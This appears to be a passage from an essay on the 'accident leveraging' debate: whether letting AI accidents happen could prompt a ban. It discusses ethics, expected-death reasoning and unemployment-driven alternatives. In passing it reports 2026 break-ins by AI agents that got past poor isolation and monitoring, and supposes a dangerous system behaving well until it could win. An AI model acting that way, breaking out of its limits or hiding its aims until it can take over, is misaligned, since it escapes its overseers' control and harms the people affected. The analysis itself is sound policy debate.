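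If larger accidents are more likely to end AI development, safety measures could also help by postponing the first accident until it is large enough to frighten people. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne considered a version of this idea in the first paper and called it somewhat naive, but admitted that they couldn't refute it. Anyone who expects accidents to lead to a ban, and large accidents to do so more reliably, can't assume that early, small accidents are the most useful.

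The story of the city also assumes that people would do nothing about a near miss. Proof that an AI system had tried to destroy a city might be enough to bring about a ban, and *AI Survival Stories* allows for this possibility. That greatly reduces the supposed downside of preventing accidents, because a developer can stop the attack and publish the evidence.

### Whether it is right to use accidents this way

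Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to adopt a strategy that makes serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, while a very large one might come too late. They worry most that there may be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to win.

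Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to the moral objection that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them. They want more effort to go into what happens after accidents. In their view, people wrongly allow an accident mainly when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. They argue that failing to do the utmost to prevent every accident does not count as wrongly allowing one, since everyone fails to do that.

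This is a good defence of campaigning after an accident. *AI Survival Stories* also suggests that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over licensing AI models before release, because licensing prevents more accidents. The defence is weaker here, because citizens ordinarily expect regulators to protect them. A regulator who chose the system that prevents fewer accidents, in the hope of a useful one, would come close to allowing an accident, even by the paper's own definition.

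Adding up expected deaths would make almost any sacrifice look justified if it might prevent a larger catastrophe. Allowing an accident that killed 10,000 people would break even if it had a 1 in 800,000 chance of saving all eight billion. But the 10,000 deaths are the only part of this calculation that anyone can be confident about. Nobody can estimate such a small effect, or even tell whether it is positive. The accident might lead to a ban, or it might lead governments to develop AI in secret. Preventing it might also teach engineers how to prevent the larger catastrophe.

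There is also a practical reason to prevent accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will have trouble persuading anyone when they cite it as an argument for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban, because unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault and trade unions have more members than AI safety groups. But they think this anger may require rapid job losses, so the strategy could mean speeding up automation in the short run and opposing policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious and could produce an authoritarian backlash.

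Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that unemployment caused by AI would lead to a lasting global ban. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, partly to protect jobs, but a rule for one state is much easier to keep than a rule for the world. If unemployed Europeans won a ban in Europe, the United States and China could carry on. AI would also become harder to give up as it did more work.

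### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence relevant to this debate, although they killed nobody and were far from a failure in the sense of premise 1. AI systems had clearly caused them, but the break-ins were small, and the companies could point to faults they knew how to fix, such as poor isolation and missing monitoring. By the standards of *AI Survival Stories*, they were unlikely to lead to a ban.

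So far they haven't led to one. The companies paused some of their work and tightened their safeguards, but the White House Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Only a few months have passed, so governments may still do more, and the reaction to a fatal accident could be very different.

The incidents support the claim that harm gets more attention than warning signs. OpenAI let its tests continue after the early signs and paused training only after the break-in at Hugging Face, which also served as a warning to Anthropic. Near misses can have some effect too, since the UK AI Security Institute is tightening its tests even though it found no real harm.

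The reactions also fit Premise 3 fairly well, because OpenAI planned to resume training once it had better safeguards, much as the climber might ask for chalk after a slip and then continue. But the case for withholding chalk depends on an early fall keeping her from climbing higher. If AI developers usually respond to small failures by improving their safeguards and carrying on, letting those failures happen won't prevent a larger one, and people will be harmed by both.
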